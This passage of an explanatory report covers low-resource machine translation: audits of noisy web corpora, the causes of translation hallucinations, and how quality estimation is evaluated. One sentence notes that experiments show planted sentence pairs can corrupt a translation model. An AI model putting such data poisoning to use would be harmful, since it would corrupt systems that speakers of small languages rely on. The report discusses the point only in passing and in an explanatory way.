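The last column shows roughly what a developer would see by picking lines at random from the audited part of each dataset. Most of those lines come from languages with a lot of data, whose text is usually better, which helps explain how the problem went unnoticed. In 87 of the 205 corpora, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 the sample had no correct lines.

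The team deliberately included the smallest corpora in each dataset, so the equal-weight averages are not estimates for all languages. However, the annotators had instructions to be forgiving, so they accepted some poor lines.

In CCAligned, 31% of the lines were not language. In 11 of its languages, more than 10% of the sample was pornographic, which makes it less surprising that Guerreiro and colleagues traced toxic hallucinations to training data. Two thirds of the pairs in WikiMatrix were wrong translations, often pairing sentences that had the same structure but stated different facts. For example, an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom was matched with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Wikipedia articles on the same subject in two languages are often written separately, so the closest match to a sentence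 may be about something else.

Sometimes a whole corpus has the wrong language label. JW300, a collection of texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, has 48 corpora labeled as sign languages, but they contain ordinary written language, mostly English or Spanish. The supposed translations from English into Zambian Sign Language are copies of the English sentences.

### Does a bad corpus explain a bad translation?

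Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with the performance of M2M-124, which was trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. M2M-124 is related to the M2M-100 models that hallucinated so often in low-resource languages. For translation into English from 21 languages, FLORES scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct lines and 0.66 with the size of the corpus. The correlation was highest (0.73) with the product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences. For translation out of English, the correlation with the share of correct lines was weaker (0.32) and could be due to chance, but the product again had the highest correlation (0.80).

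So the amount of good text seems to matter more than how clean the corpus is. The evidence is fairly thin, because it covers 21 languages and relies on an automatic score that measures average quality and doesn't count catastrophic errors. Languages with bad corpora may also differ from the others in ways that affect translation, such as script and grammar.

An audit can't show that a particular mistranslation came from a particular corpus, because developers may filter public corpora further or mix them with private data, and many don't disclose what they used. Tracing the error requires finding the offending text in the model's training data, as Guerreiro and colleagues did for the toxic hallucinations. Without that evidence, we can say only that a corpus full of mismatched pairs makes a model more likely to learn to write fluent sentences that have little to do with the source.

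Audits of small samples also disagree. Kreutzer and colleagues found 12% of the English–Lombard pairs in WikiMatrix usable, while Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, found 25% usable. The gap is large for two samples of 100 lines, and some of it probably comes from how strict the annotators were. A quick audit is still enough to decide whether to trust the corpus, since both results lead to the same decision.

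### Machine translations that return as training data

A translation system can learn an earlier system's mistakes from a corpus, even if the corpus is in the right language and every pair is correctly matched. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for machine translation by counting how many languages each sentence appears in. They started from CCMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs mined from web crawls, and linked pairs that had a sentence in common. If "hello" is paired with Spanish "hola" in one place and with Portuguese "olá" in another, the three form a group with a "multi-way parallelism" of three. This gave 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages.

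Of these sentences, 57.1% belonged to groups of three or more languages. The average parallelism was 4.0 for the ten languages with the most data in the collection and 8.6 for the ten with the least. A person might translate a web page into one or two languages, but translating a routine article, such as tips for new boat owners, into eight usually takes software.

Translations scored lower in larger groups, which supports the conclusion that machines wrote most of the translated text. Thompson and colleagues scored them with a model that predicts quality without a human reference translation. The average was 74.5 in groups of two languages and 68.3 in groups of eight or more. They scored only pairs of English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, because they expected the model to be most accurate for those languages, so for low-resource languages the conclusion is inferred from group sizes.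 Scripture could also produce large groups, because it exists in many languages, but religious text made up only about 5% of the English sentences in the largest groups.

The 57.1% figure covers only sentences for which the miners had found a translation, so it doesn't mean that 57% of the web is machine-translated. Only 9.4% of the English sentences in the underlying crawls had a translation, though the share was much larger in many smaller languages.

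Matching software makes the problem worse. Thompson and colleagues found that the matching tool LASER scores machine translations about three percentage points closer to the source than professional human translations, so anyone who keeps the best-scoring pairs will tend to favor machine translations. Their crawls date from 2017 to 2020, and languages that no translation system supported then could not have this problem. Systems now cover more than a thousand languages, so many more languages can have it.

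Katz and colleagues examined about 144,000 pages in the Yiddish part of mC4. They looked for web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic versions of the same site, ran a second language classifier, and checked hundreds of sites by hand. They found that 42% of the pages came from known Yiddish sources, at least 30% were machine translations, and 22% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet.

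Volunteers and hobbyists also add machine translations to Wikipedia. Contributors to four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of the articles there were uncorrected machine translations. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had published nearly every article in the Greenlandic edition, which has since closed. The practice extends to larger editions and newer software. Holwerda (2026) reports in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* that editors restricted a group of paid contributors after finding invented content in articles the group had translated with AI.

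How much this harms translation systems depends on how much of their training text comes from Wikipedia. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web corpus with 1,868 combinations of language and script. Wikipedia supplies only a small fraction of the documents for most of them. The harm could be serious for the exceptions, but nobody seems to have measured it for translation into Greenlandic.

Most of these pages come from people who wanted advertising income or meant well. Researchers have shown in experiments that planted sentence pairs can corrupt a translation model, and a model trained on a small corpus should take fewer pairs to corrupt. It is unknown how often anyone does this deliberately.

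### Scripture as the main source of text

For 70% of the language-script combinations in *FineWeb2*, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia websites, mostly Bible websites. Translators have put the Bible into far more languages than any other long book, and its numbered verses make it easy to pair sentences across languages. But if a system's training data for a language is mainly scripture, it probably doesn't include the words for insulin or a bank transfer, and it has few examples of how people write to each other.

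The bias toward religious text also reinforces itself. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues point out that scripture is the only training text for most of the languages that the broadest language classifiers cover. When GlotLID sorts mixed web pages, it tends to pick out religious text, so the next corpus contains even more of it. A conversation in the same language is more likely to be mislabeled.

Nheengatu shows that an alternative is possible. In the training corpus that Carraro and colleagues built, only 23 sentence pairs, or 0.2%, are religious. They matched the Nheengatu translation of the Brazilian constitution with the Portuguese original by article, paragraph and item number rather than by similarity scores. When the numbers and the text disagreed, they could check the exact place, and they found mislabeled items and a missing block of amendments in the printed translation. Few languages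 of this size have such a document, though, and the translation took fifteen Indigenous translators two years.

### What has improved since 2021

Signoroni and Rychlý's audit of Lombard corpora is a good test of progress because it includes recent ones. Lombard has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and Switzerland. A native speaker of one of its eastern varieties read 100 random examples from each corpus.

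| Corpus | Size | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English–Lombard pairs from the web | 8,725,803 | 1% |
| HPLT 3.0, Lombard web text (2025) | 1,608,399 | 12% |
| Glot500, Lombard text | 342,156 | 45% |
| WikiMatrix, English–Lombard pairs | 10,435 | 25% |
| OLDI Seed, curated English–Lombard pairs | 6,193 | 99% |

The largest corpora have the worst quality. Much of the HPLT text was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese, a problem that Caswell and colleagues had described five years earlier. In a sample of 100 pairs from the NLLB set, only one was good. The set may still contain more good pairs than the curated one, since 1% of its 8.7 million pairs is 87,000. But a sample that small is compatible with anything from about 2,000 to 470,000 good pairs, and they are of little use without a reliable way to separate them from the rest.

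Automatic cleaning can also remove too much. When Kreutzer and colleagues filtered the noisiest CCAligned corpora with a neural language classifier, the median share of correct lines rose from 14% to 44%, but the filter also removed more than three quarters of the correct lines. The Lingala corpus shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000.

The clearest progress since then has come from people working on one language at a time. OLDI Seed is nearly free of errors in Lombard. Katz and colleagues trained a Yiddish language model on their book-based corpus, and it outperformed open models of similar size. Checking a corpus also takes little work. In the 2021 audit, reading 100 lines took between two minutes and two hours, and volunteers who didn't speak the language agreed with speakers on whether a CCAligned line was acceptable 79% of the time. AI agents may reduce that work further. *Can an Agent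 Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) applies one to the Slovak part of FineWeb2.

### Errors in the test sets

The same faults turn up in the text researchers use to measure translation quality. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) took its test sentences from web-mined collections, using the NLLB set for Fongbe, a language of Benin. Of 50 reference pairs checked, 32% were religious, and some were in the wrong language or had garbled characters. The 50 pairs averaged 2.94 out of 5 for quality. A perfect translation could lose points for not matching a bad reference.

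FLORES is much better because professional translators produced it, but it has problems too. Signoroni and Rychlý found that all the Lombard pairs they sampled were correctly matched, but the pairs mixed several spelling systems, and only about 15% followed eastern ones. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) applied a stricter standard, having people re-evaluate translation quality in four languages, and found it lower than originally reported for FLORES+, even in Japanese. These findings are compatible because a correctly matched translation can still be poor.

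Other problems can make scores too high. Test sentences leak into training data, and *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) warns that leaked FLORES text can also affect scores in other translation directions. The style of the test text matters too. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found that translation systems mostly scored higher on a version of FLORES rewritten by a GPT model than on the original, and that their ranking could change. As more of Wikipedia is written or edited with language models, new test sets drawn from it may become easier.

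For the rarest languages, the main concern is that a good score on translated encyclopedia sentences may not mean a system works well in ordinary use. *Languages Still Left Behind* tested this in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. Meta's NLLB models did best on FLORES+, the standard test, but poorly on stories and conversations. Models with additional training on text from the Jinghpaw community did better on the stories and conversations, but their FLORES+ scores fell, so a developer relying on FLORES+ would have chosen a model that was worse for speakers.

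## Why does a shortage of data produce severe errors and not just clumsy ones?

A system that translates from Sinhala into English learns to write English from every language pair that includes English, but it learns what Sinhala words mean mostly from a small amount of Sinhala data. When it gets the Sinhala wrong, it is therefore likely to produce a good English sentence about something else. When translating into Sinhala, the system handles the English source well but has seen little Sinhala, so its failures are more often garbled or in the wrong language. This account explains a lot, but researchers have tested its parts mainly on German, French and Chinese, and some measurements don't fit it.

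### How fluent text can lose its source

The probability of a translation, as shown earlier, is a product with one factor for each output word. If *h*ₜ stands for the words written before word *t*, we can split each factor in two:

P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *h*ₜ) = P(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ) × *s*ₜ, where *s*ₜ = P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *h*ₜ) ÷ P(*y*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

The first part is the probability of the word given only the words before it. The second part, *s*ₜ, corrects for the source, and is above 1 for words that the source makes more likely and below 1 for words that it makes less likely. The network doesn't compute the two parts separately, but the split helps to show what goes wrong. If a model has learned nothing about the source language, *s*ₜ is always 1, and the most probable "translation" is a common sentence in the target language.

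Suppose the source means "The goat is sick". All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| Next word | From the English words alone | Well-trained model | Poorly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "goat" after "The" | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| "sick" after "The goat is" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| "film" after "The" | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| "good" after "The film is" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

If "The" and "is" are equally probable in both sentences, we can compare the sentences by multiplying the probabilities of the other two words. The well-trained model gives "The goat is sick" a probability of 0.72 and "The film is good" 0.00002. The poorly trained model gives them 0.003 and 0.008, so it ranks the film sentence higher. It has learned something, since the source doubles the probability of "goat", but the film sentence is ten times as probable in English and the correction is too small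 to overcome that.

Both models assign a low probability to a clumsy translation such as "The goat are sick", because "are" rarely follows "The goat" in English, and a lack of Sinhala data doesn't change that. Once the poorly trained model has written "film", the next words also have to fit a sentence about a film, and the weak correction is unlikely to make the model mention the goat.

### Measuring the influence of the source

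*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measures how much each predicted word depends on the source. The method starts with the score of the most probable next word and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the units that contributed to it, keeping the total constant. Every source word and every earlier output word ends up with a share of the prediction, and the shares add up to 1. The source words account for the whole prediction of the first output word, and their combined share generally falls as the translation gets longer.

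In one study, researchers trained English–French models on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. Models with more data generally relied more on the source sentence, as the account above predicts. But even the smallest training set was about 70 times the size of the Nheengatu corpus, so applying this result to truly low-resource languages is an extrapolation. The researchers also made a model continue from the beginning of an unrelated sentence. The source sentence's share of the influence on the output dropped at every later position, even when the unrelated beginning was only one token long.

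These results suggested that hallucinations occur when the source's total share is low. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), using hallucinations that a model had produced by itself. They misspelled, capitalised or inserted words in English sentences and collected 2,200 cases in which the change turned a reasonable Chinese translation into something very different. But the source's total share was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the good translations.

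The pattern of source-word contributions was a better sign of hallucination than their total. In a good translation, the source words that contribute most change as the output progresses. In the hallucinations, a few source words, mostly near the beginning, made up most of the source's contribution throughout. The total can't show this concentration, because the model was still using the source.

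The two studies may disagree because Voita and colleagues forced the model to continue from unrelated text. The type of hallucination and the method of measurement may matter too. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues found that in German-to-English translation, a low total share from the source text, measured with ALTI+, identified fully detached hallucinations almost perfectly but repetitive ones much less reliably (*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, 2022).

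The main evidence for low-resource languages is the 2023 study of M2M-100, in which Guerreiro and colleagues found that the models tended to rely less on the source in low-resource pairs. Part of this evidence is circular, because the team used low source contributions to find detached hallucinations. The comparison with SMaLL100 is more informative. That model generates text with 3 layers instead of 12, and its source contributions were higher at every resource level, as we would expect if a powerful text generator can outweigh a weak source. But its developers also balanced the training data across languages and moved the target-language code to the part of the network that processes the source, so we can't attribute the difference to the smaller generator alone.

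### Mismatched pairs and memorised sentences

Bad training pairs can teach a model to produce output unrelated to the source. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt added 21,000 mismatched pairs to a German–English corpus of 160,000 pairs, using a different pattern of mismatch for each model. They tested the models on 21 sentences from outside the original corpus.

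| Mismatched pairs added | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | No hallucinations |
| Different sources, each with a different wrong translation | 7 of 21 hallucinated | 3 of 21 |
| Many sources with the same wrong translation | 9 of 21, mostly copies of training sentences | 2 of 21, both copies |
| The same source with many wrong translations | 16 of 21 repetitive | 10 of 21 repetitive |
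| The same wrong pair, repeated 1,000 times | Learned wrong translation every time | Learned wrong translation every time |

The test sentences in the last two rows had appeared in the bad pairs. The test sources in the two rows above them were not in the models' training data, so the models were also hallucinating on new sentences.

BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation, hardly changed on the ordinary test set. For German to English, it was 33.7 without the bad pairs and between 33.3 and 34.0 with them. The bad pairs and the 21 test sentences came from a different collection of text, which suggests that the damage was mostly limited to text resembling the bad pairs. A developer who tests only on clean text could miss it.

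Some real hallucinations seem to occur because many different source sentences were paired with the same wrong translation in the training data. In the Chinese experiment, a misspelled sentence about Republicans living abroad became a notice that site administrators may delete comments. A German hotel text inviting guests to open the windows and enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Notices and stock phrases like these are common on web pages, so matching software has many chances to pair them with the wrong sentence.

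The toxic hallucinations of M2M-100 follow the same pattern. The model produced the same toxic text for different source sentences, and Guerreiro and colleagues found exact matches among the translations in the web data used to build the training set. Switching to another M2M model trained on the same data was less likely to fix a detached hallucination than an oscillatory one, which also suggests that the data causes detached hallucinations.

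Scarcity can make the problem worse because developers often generate extra training data by machine. In back-translation, they translate target-language text into the source language and train on the pairs. Raunak and colleagues had their models retranslate the original training sentences and counted suspected hallucinations automatically. They found 120 from the model trained on clean data and 688 from the model whose training data paired many source sentences with the same wrong translation. A new system trained on that output would start with more bad pairs than the first system had.

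Memorisation is another possible cause. The same team trained ten models on random parts of the corpus and measured how much better a model translated a sentence when that sentence was in its training data. They took the 100 sentences with the largest difference, which they treated as memorised, and 100 others, and put a common word in front of each. This caused hallucinations in 51 of the memorised sentences and 1 of the others. When they used a cruder measure of memorisation, whether the model reproduced the whole reference exactly, the counts were 8 and 4.

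The memorised sentences were often odd, such as "mjam, mjam" translated as "gobble, gobble". In a small corpus, many more constructions appear only once, so a model presumably has to memorise more of them. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't vary the size of the corpus.

### Learning from correct beginnings

During standard training, a model predicts each word from the source text and the correct words before it. When translating, it continues from its own words, some of which may be wrong, and it hasn't been trained to recover from those errors. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

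In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a German–English system on medical text and then tested it on legal and technical text, film subtitles and the Koran. It hallucinated on 33% of the unfamiliar text but only 1% of the medical text. It translated a Koran verse telling readers not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines".

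They then continued training with minimum risk training. The model writes several complete translations of a sentence, and training makes the ones closer to the reference more probable. This exposes the model to its own output, and it reduced hallucinations on unfamiliar text from 33% to 26%. Exposure bias therefore seems to cause some of the hallucinations, but most remained.

Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities that the model gave to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the correct translation was clearly more probable for the first few words, and after that the two were about equally probable. This resembles the invented example, where *s*ₜ is near 1. Once the model has produced the first few words of a hallucination, being wrong hardly lowers the probability of the words that follow.

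This also explains why a more thorough search can make translations worse. The hallucination rate was 27% when the software kept only the best candidate at each step, 33% when it kept four and 39% when it kept fifty. When the software keeps more candidates, it is less likely to discard a hallucination with an improbable beginning before its overall probability catches up with the others.

The experiment concerns unfamiliar text rather than scarce data, but the two often go together because almost any everyday sentence is unfamiliar to a system trained mainly on scripture. Wang and Sennrich also trained a system for Romansh, a small language of Switzerland, on 100,000 sentence pairs from legal text. Minimum risk training raised its BLEU score on blogs from 18.0 to 18.7, but they didn't count hallucinations in that language.

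*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compares small models trained on the output of a larger one. Some learned from one translation of each sentence and others from up to ten, which exposed the second group to more varied ways of beginning a translation. In most directions between English and Swahili, Igbo or Bambara, the models trained on several translations hallucinated less.

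The exception was English to Bambara, where training on the larger model's ten most probable translations increased hallucinations. The larger model was already poor at Bambara, so its additional translations were probably even worse. The gains elsewhere may come partly from richer vocabulary as well as from more varied beginnings, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of exposure bias.

### Words split into fragments

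Translation software splits rare words into pieces. It usually chooses the pieces by frequency, so a common English word often stays whole while a word in a low-resource language may be split into several. The model then has to infer the meaning from pieces that also appear in unrelated words, sometimes in other languages.

One system that Xu and colleagues studied, trained on 5 million German–English pairs, translated an all-capitals German sentence about the right to choose one's profession as text about "THE PRIVACY OF ANY OTHER CLAIM", including the non-word "EXTRAINING". The German words were ordinary, but the system had probably seen few of them in capitals and had to process them as unusual fragments. The team attributed a similar failure to rare or unseen tokens.

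It is still a hypothesis that fragmentation contributes to severe errors in low-resource languages. Its effect is hard to separate from that of scarce data, because a word that the software splits into many pieces usually also has few training examples. A fair test would be to train two systems on the same sentence pairs and change only how the words are split.

### Output in the wrong language

A multilingual model uses the same parameters for many languages, and a code or instruction specifies the output language. This sharing is a major reason such models do better in low-resource languages than models trained on one language pair. Much of a model's ability in Bhojpuri may come from Hindi, a close relative with far more text.

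The same sharing may also cause a model to write in the wrong language. If a model has seen little Bhojpuri, a Hindi word can be the most probable next word even when the user asked for Bhojpuri. That word then makes more Hindi likely, just as "film" made "good" likely. This could explain why WMT 2025 systems produced Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic.

Mislabeled training data would also have this effect. A model trained on the mislabeled Lombard corpus could write a neighbouring language because text in that language was labeled Lombard. To tell the causes apart, researchers could correct the labels, or remove the larger related language from the training data, and see whether the model still writes the wrong language. Without such a test, transfer is a plausible but unproven cause.

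### Translation into English and out of it

*Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) describes the main danger in Sinhala-to-English translation as confident English with little connection to the source. The paper gives this as the reason for building a detector but doesn't test whether it causes severe errors. A smaller problem is that spoken Sinhala often leaves out the subject. English usually needs one, so the system has to add a "he" or "they" that isn't in the source.

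In the M2M-100 results, the source's share was lower and hallucinations were more common in translation out of English than into it. Some of these hallucinations were in the wrong language, but that doesn't explain why the source's share was lower across all language pairs. Fluent English is therefore not the whole explanation, since if it were, detachment should be worst in translation into English.

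One possible explanation is that a model trained on little Tamil has still memorized some Tamil sentences and falls back on them. The toxic hallucinations fit this, since they appeared mainly in translation out of English and the same ones recurred for different source sentences. If so, a weak command of the target language could also lead to text unrelated to the source, because the model can produce few other sentences. Fluent but invented text is more typical of translation into English, but it also happens in translation out of English.

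### Why the evidence on hallucination types conflicts

In the M2M-100 study, detached hallucinations made up a larger share in low-resource languages than in others. The 2022 paper by Guerreiro and colleagues found the opposite. It used 7,000 translations from each of two separate systems and counted a translation as a hallucination if at least two of three annotators gave it the lowest score. Nepali to English, a low-resource pair, had 30 hallucinations, almost all oscillatory. Romanian to English, which has more data, had 237, almost all fully detached.

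Noise in the training data may explain the Romanian result, since *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) notes that the Romanian–English system was trained on noisier data. In the experiment with mismatched pairs, models trained on the same amount of data either repeated themselves or wrote unrelated text, depending on the pattern of the noise.

Translation direction may explain part of the Nepali result, because the M2M-100 averages for low-resource languages combine translation into and out of English. The studies also counted hallucinations differently, as one inferred them from human scores and the other used automatic detectors. Changing the cut-off score can greatly change the count. *Reducing Hallucinations* treated translations scoring below 25 as hallucinations and found 567 for Romanian in a larger sample from the same dataset.

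The M2M-100 study is the better guide to low-resource languages in general because it is broader than the Nepali result, which comes from 30 sentences from one system. But the Nepali result is a good reason not to assume that hallucinations in a particular low-resource language will be detached. When Dale and colleagues tested hallucination and omission detectors in 18 translation directions, most conclusions drawn from a single language pair did not hold, and conclusions about causes probably call for the same caution.

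### Which causes apply to large language models

Large language models also write token by token, so their text can still drift away from the source. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) found that low contributions from the source were associated with hallucinations in Tower, a language model specialised for translation, but not in the general-purpose Llama 2. Both models are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

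Mismatched pairs should matter less for a model that learns mostly from monolingual text, though they can cause errors again when developers train it further on translations. Text with the wrong language label remains a problem because monolingual corpora contain it too.

Chance may also play a larger role. When Guerreiro and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2023 to translate again after a hallucination caused by a misspelling or similar change, most of the hallucinations disappeared. The model could evidently translate those sentences, even though its first attempt had failed. This is weak evidence about languages that a model has barely learned, because the test left out the worst failures.

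Exposure bias may now be weaker, because developers often train models by rewarding complete translations that a judge rates highly, which resembles minimum risk training. The benefit depends on the judge, as Cohere found with low-resource languages. Models that reason before answering can also draft a translation, compare it with the source and correct it, so an early wrong word no longer has to determine the rest. This may help explain why the gap between languages is so small for the strongest models of 2026, but broader training data could explain it equally well.

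## How does quality estimation work in a language it was not trained on?

A quality estimation (QE) system can score translations in a language for which it has no human-scored examples, because much of what it learns from other languages carries over. How well this works depends largely on whether its neural network was trained on text in that language. If it was, the scores often rank translations roughly as people would, and they are best at separating broken translations from usable ones. Otherwise, the scores can be close to random. Even good systems can give very high scores to fluent text in the wrong language, and the same score can mean different things in different languages.

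### From sentences to scores

Most QE systems start with a multilingual encoder, which turns text into lists of numbers. Developers first train the encoder on ordinary text in many languages, typically by hiding words and having it predict them, so this step needs no human scores of translation quality. XLM-R, the most common encoder in this field, covers about 100 languages.

Specia and colleagues based one of their 2021 baselines on a simple design called TransQuest. The software joins the source and the translation into one input, with a separator between them, and the encoder turns the pair into a list of numbers, *h*. A small extra layer then computes a score:

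predicted score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Training adjusts the weights *w*, the constant *b* and usually the encoder itself to bring the predictions close to human scores. QE in a new language relies on the encoder representing that language and the training languages in similar ways. If it does this for Khmer and Nepali, weights learned from Nepali will also work for Khmer.

CometKiwi adds a second layer that labels each word of the translation as good or bad, and it learns scoring and labeling together. Its training data must therefore include word labels as well as scores. Researchers usually get the word labels by having someone correct the machine translation and marking the words that changed.

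xCOMET predicts a score and also marks error spans as minor, major or critical, which it learns from MQM annotations. In principle this suits the search for a single dangerous word. In practice it marks far too much: Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, counted 6.8 marked spans per paragraph from xCOMET and 0.7 from a human annotator.

MetricX is a version of the multilingual language model mT5 that Google fine-tuned to predict an error score from 0 (best) to 25. GEMBA prompts a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 with the source and the translation, and asks for either a score from 0 to 100 or a list of errors, which a formula turns into a score. It needs no training on translations and no human labels, though a few scored examples in the prompt can help. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) found in *CompactQE* that prompted open models with up to 30 billion parameters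 were good at ranking whole translation systems but much worse at ranking individual segments, which is the ability needed to catch a catastrophic error.

### Which languages have human labels?

Few languages have human labels of translation quality, and labels that mark error spans are scarcer than plain scores. Alastruey and colleagues gathered as many labels as they could to train BLASER 3, a QE system meant to cover far more languages than earlier ones. The table shows four of the protocols they used.

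| Human label | Translation directions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| XSTS, similarity of meaning from 1 to 5 | 121 | 422,000 |
| Direct assessment (DA) | 46 | 745,000 |
| MQM | 12 | 187,000 |
| ESA | 9 | 72,000 |

All the protocols together covered 204 translation directions, while Meta's translation models cover more than 1,600 languages. *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2022) reports that the task's MQM training data covered only Chinese to English, English to German and English to Russian. So the systems that could identify a single dangerous word have had the least training data in low-resource languages.

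Training also discards some of the information in DA scores. Some raters are stricter than others, so researchers convert each score *s* to *z* = (*s* − *m*) ÷ *d*, where *m* and *d* are the mean and standard deviation of that rater's scores. If a rater works on only one language pair, the average translation in that pair gets a *z* of 0 whether it is excellent or nearly useless. A model trained on *z* scores therefore learns which translations are worse than usual for the pair.

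### A puzzle from WMT 2021

Researchers mostly judge QE by its correlation with human scores. For automatic scores *a* and human scores *h* with averages *ā* and *h̄*, Pearson's correlation is

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*h* − *h̄*) ÷ √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*h* − *h̄*)²)

Pearson's correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order of the translations matters.

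At WMT 2021, the best correlations were highest for some of the less-resourced pairs, as they had been the year before:

| Translation direction | Best Pearson correlation, 2020 | Best, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Nepali to English | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Estonian to English | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Russian to English | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Sinhala to English | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| English to Chinese | 0.54 | 0.60 |
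| English to German | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Every language pair had 7,000 scored translations for training, so the number of labels can't explain the differences. German and Chinese also have far more text than Nepali, which should have made their translations easier to score.

Specia and colleagues attributed this to the translations. The Romanian data included hallucinations unrelated to the source, which should be trivial to detect. The German translations were probably good on the whole, so their scores varied little and QE systems had to predict small differences, which is harder.

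This fits Romanian better than Nepali, for which Guerreiro and colleagues found far fewer hallucinations. Specia and colleagues also suggested that QE systems rely heavily on the target language, which was English for all the high-scoring pairs. Sinhala is evidence against this idea, because it was also translated into English but scored little better than Chinese.

Later evidence gives the first explanation some support. In 2022, Zerva and colleagues saw higher correlations for Khmer and Pashto, which had a balanced mix of good and bad translations, than for Marathi and Japanese, whose scores were more skewed. In *IndicQE-APE*, Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026) compared nine language pairs and found that QE systems tended to do better on pairs whose human scores were more spread out. The correlation was 0.53, which could be due to chance with so few pairs.

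### A high correlation can hide missed errors

Suppose a person and a QE system score ten translations:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 30 | 25 | 8 | 5 |
| QE | 93 | 91 | 84 | 82 | 74 | 71 | 10 | 12 | 28 | 30 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.93, higher than any result in the WMT table. But a reviewer with time to check only the two translations with the lowest QE scores would read G and H and miss I and J, the only ones that the person scored below 10. Recall for the worst errors would be zero. The correlation is high because the system separates the six good translations from the four bad ones, and the order within the bad group hardly affects the correlation.

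A high correlation can hide rare errors even more easily. Suppose the human scores for 99 translations have an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 20, and the QE system predicts every one exactly. The hundredth translation is a fluent hallucination that a person scores 5 and the system scores 70. The correlation between the human and predicted scores is still 0.95, although the system has missed the only catastrophic error.

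A low correlation can also be misleading. A system with a correlation of 0.58 on mostly good German translations might catch every catastrophic error but be bad at telling a translation scored 80 from one scored 90. Only a test that counts caught and missed errors can show whether it catches them, which is the purpose of WMT's critical error tasks.

### Zero-shot tests: Pashto, Khmer and Yoruba

A zero-shot test uses a language pair for which the QE system had no human-scored training examples. WMT 2021 included four such pairs. The best correlations were 0.68 for Khmer to English, 0.65 for Pashto to English, 0.58 for English to Czech and 0.36 for English to Japanese. The Khmer and Pashto correlations were higher than the one for German, which had 7,000 training examples. The organisers suspected that the Japanese result was low because of a fault in how they had segmented the text.

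These tests were fairly lenient. Teams knew the languages in advance and could generate artificial training examples from parallel data, and Specia and colleagues attribute the good results mostly to this. XLM-R's pretraining data also included Khmer and Pashto text, and the translations being judged were in English. The tests didn't cover translation from English into Khmer, which a Khmer speaker would need to read an English text.

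In the harder 2022 test, the organisers kept the language secret until they released the test data, 1,010 Wikipedia sentences that Google Translate had translated from English into Yoruba. The winning team's average Spearman correlation was 0.605 for the other five language pairs and 0.572 with Yoruba included, which implies about 0.41 for Yoruba alone. The same calculation gives about zero for the organisers' baseline.

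According to Zerva and colleagues, performance seemed to depend on whether the encoder had been trained on Yoruba text. The winning team combined two encoders, one of which, RemBERT, had been trained on it. A correlation of 0.41 may also be better than it looks, because the annotators' scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.49 with each other.

### Metrics for African languages

The two obvious ways to improve QE for a neglected language are to use an encoder that represents the language better or to collect human scores in it. Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023) tested the first in *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*. They needed human scores only to check the results, and collected them for 13 language pairs, mostly from English into African languages such as Hausa, Igbo, Luo and Twi.

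Full MQM proved too complicated for annotators without specialist training, so the team simplified it. At least two bilingual native speakers highlighted additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated words in each translation, then scored from 0 to 100 how well it preserved the meaning. They judged fluency separately. The team discarded translations whose scores differed by more than 34 points.

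The AfriCOMET models learned to score translations using data from well-resourced languages. Their encoder, AfroXLM-R, is XLM-R further trained on 17 African languages. The last two columns below show models trained on the same human scores but with different encoders. The figures are Spearman correlations for scoring without a reference translation.

| From English into | CometKiwi | GPT-4 | General encoder | African encoder |
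|---|---|---|---|---|
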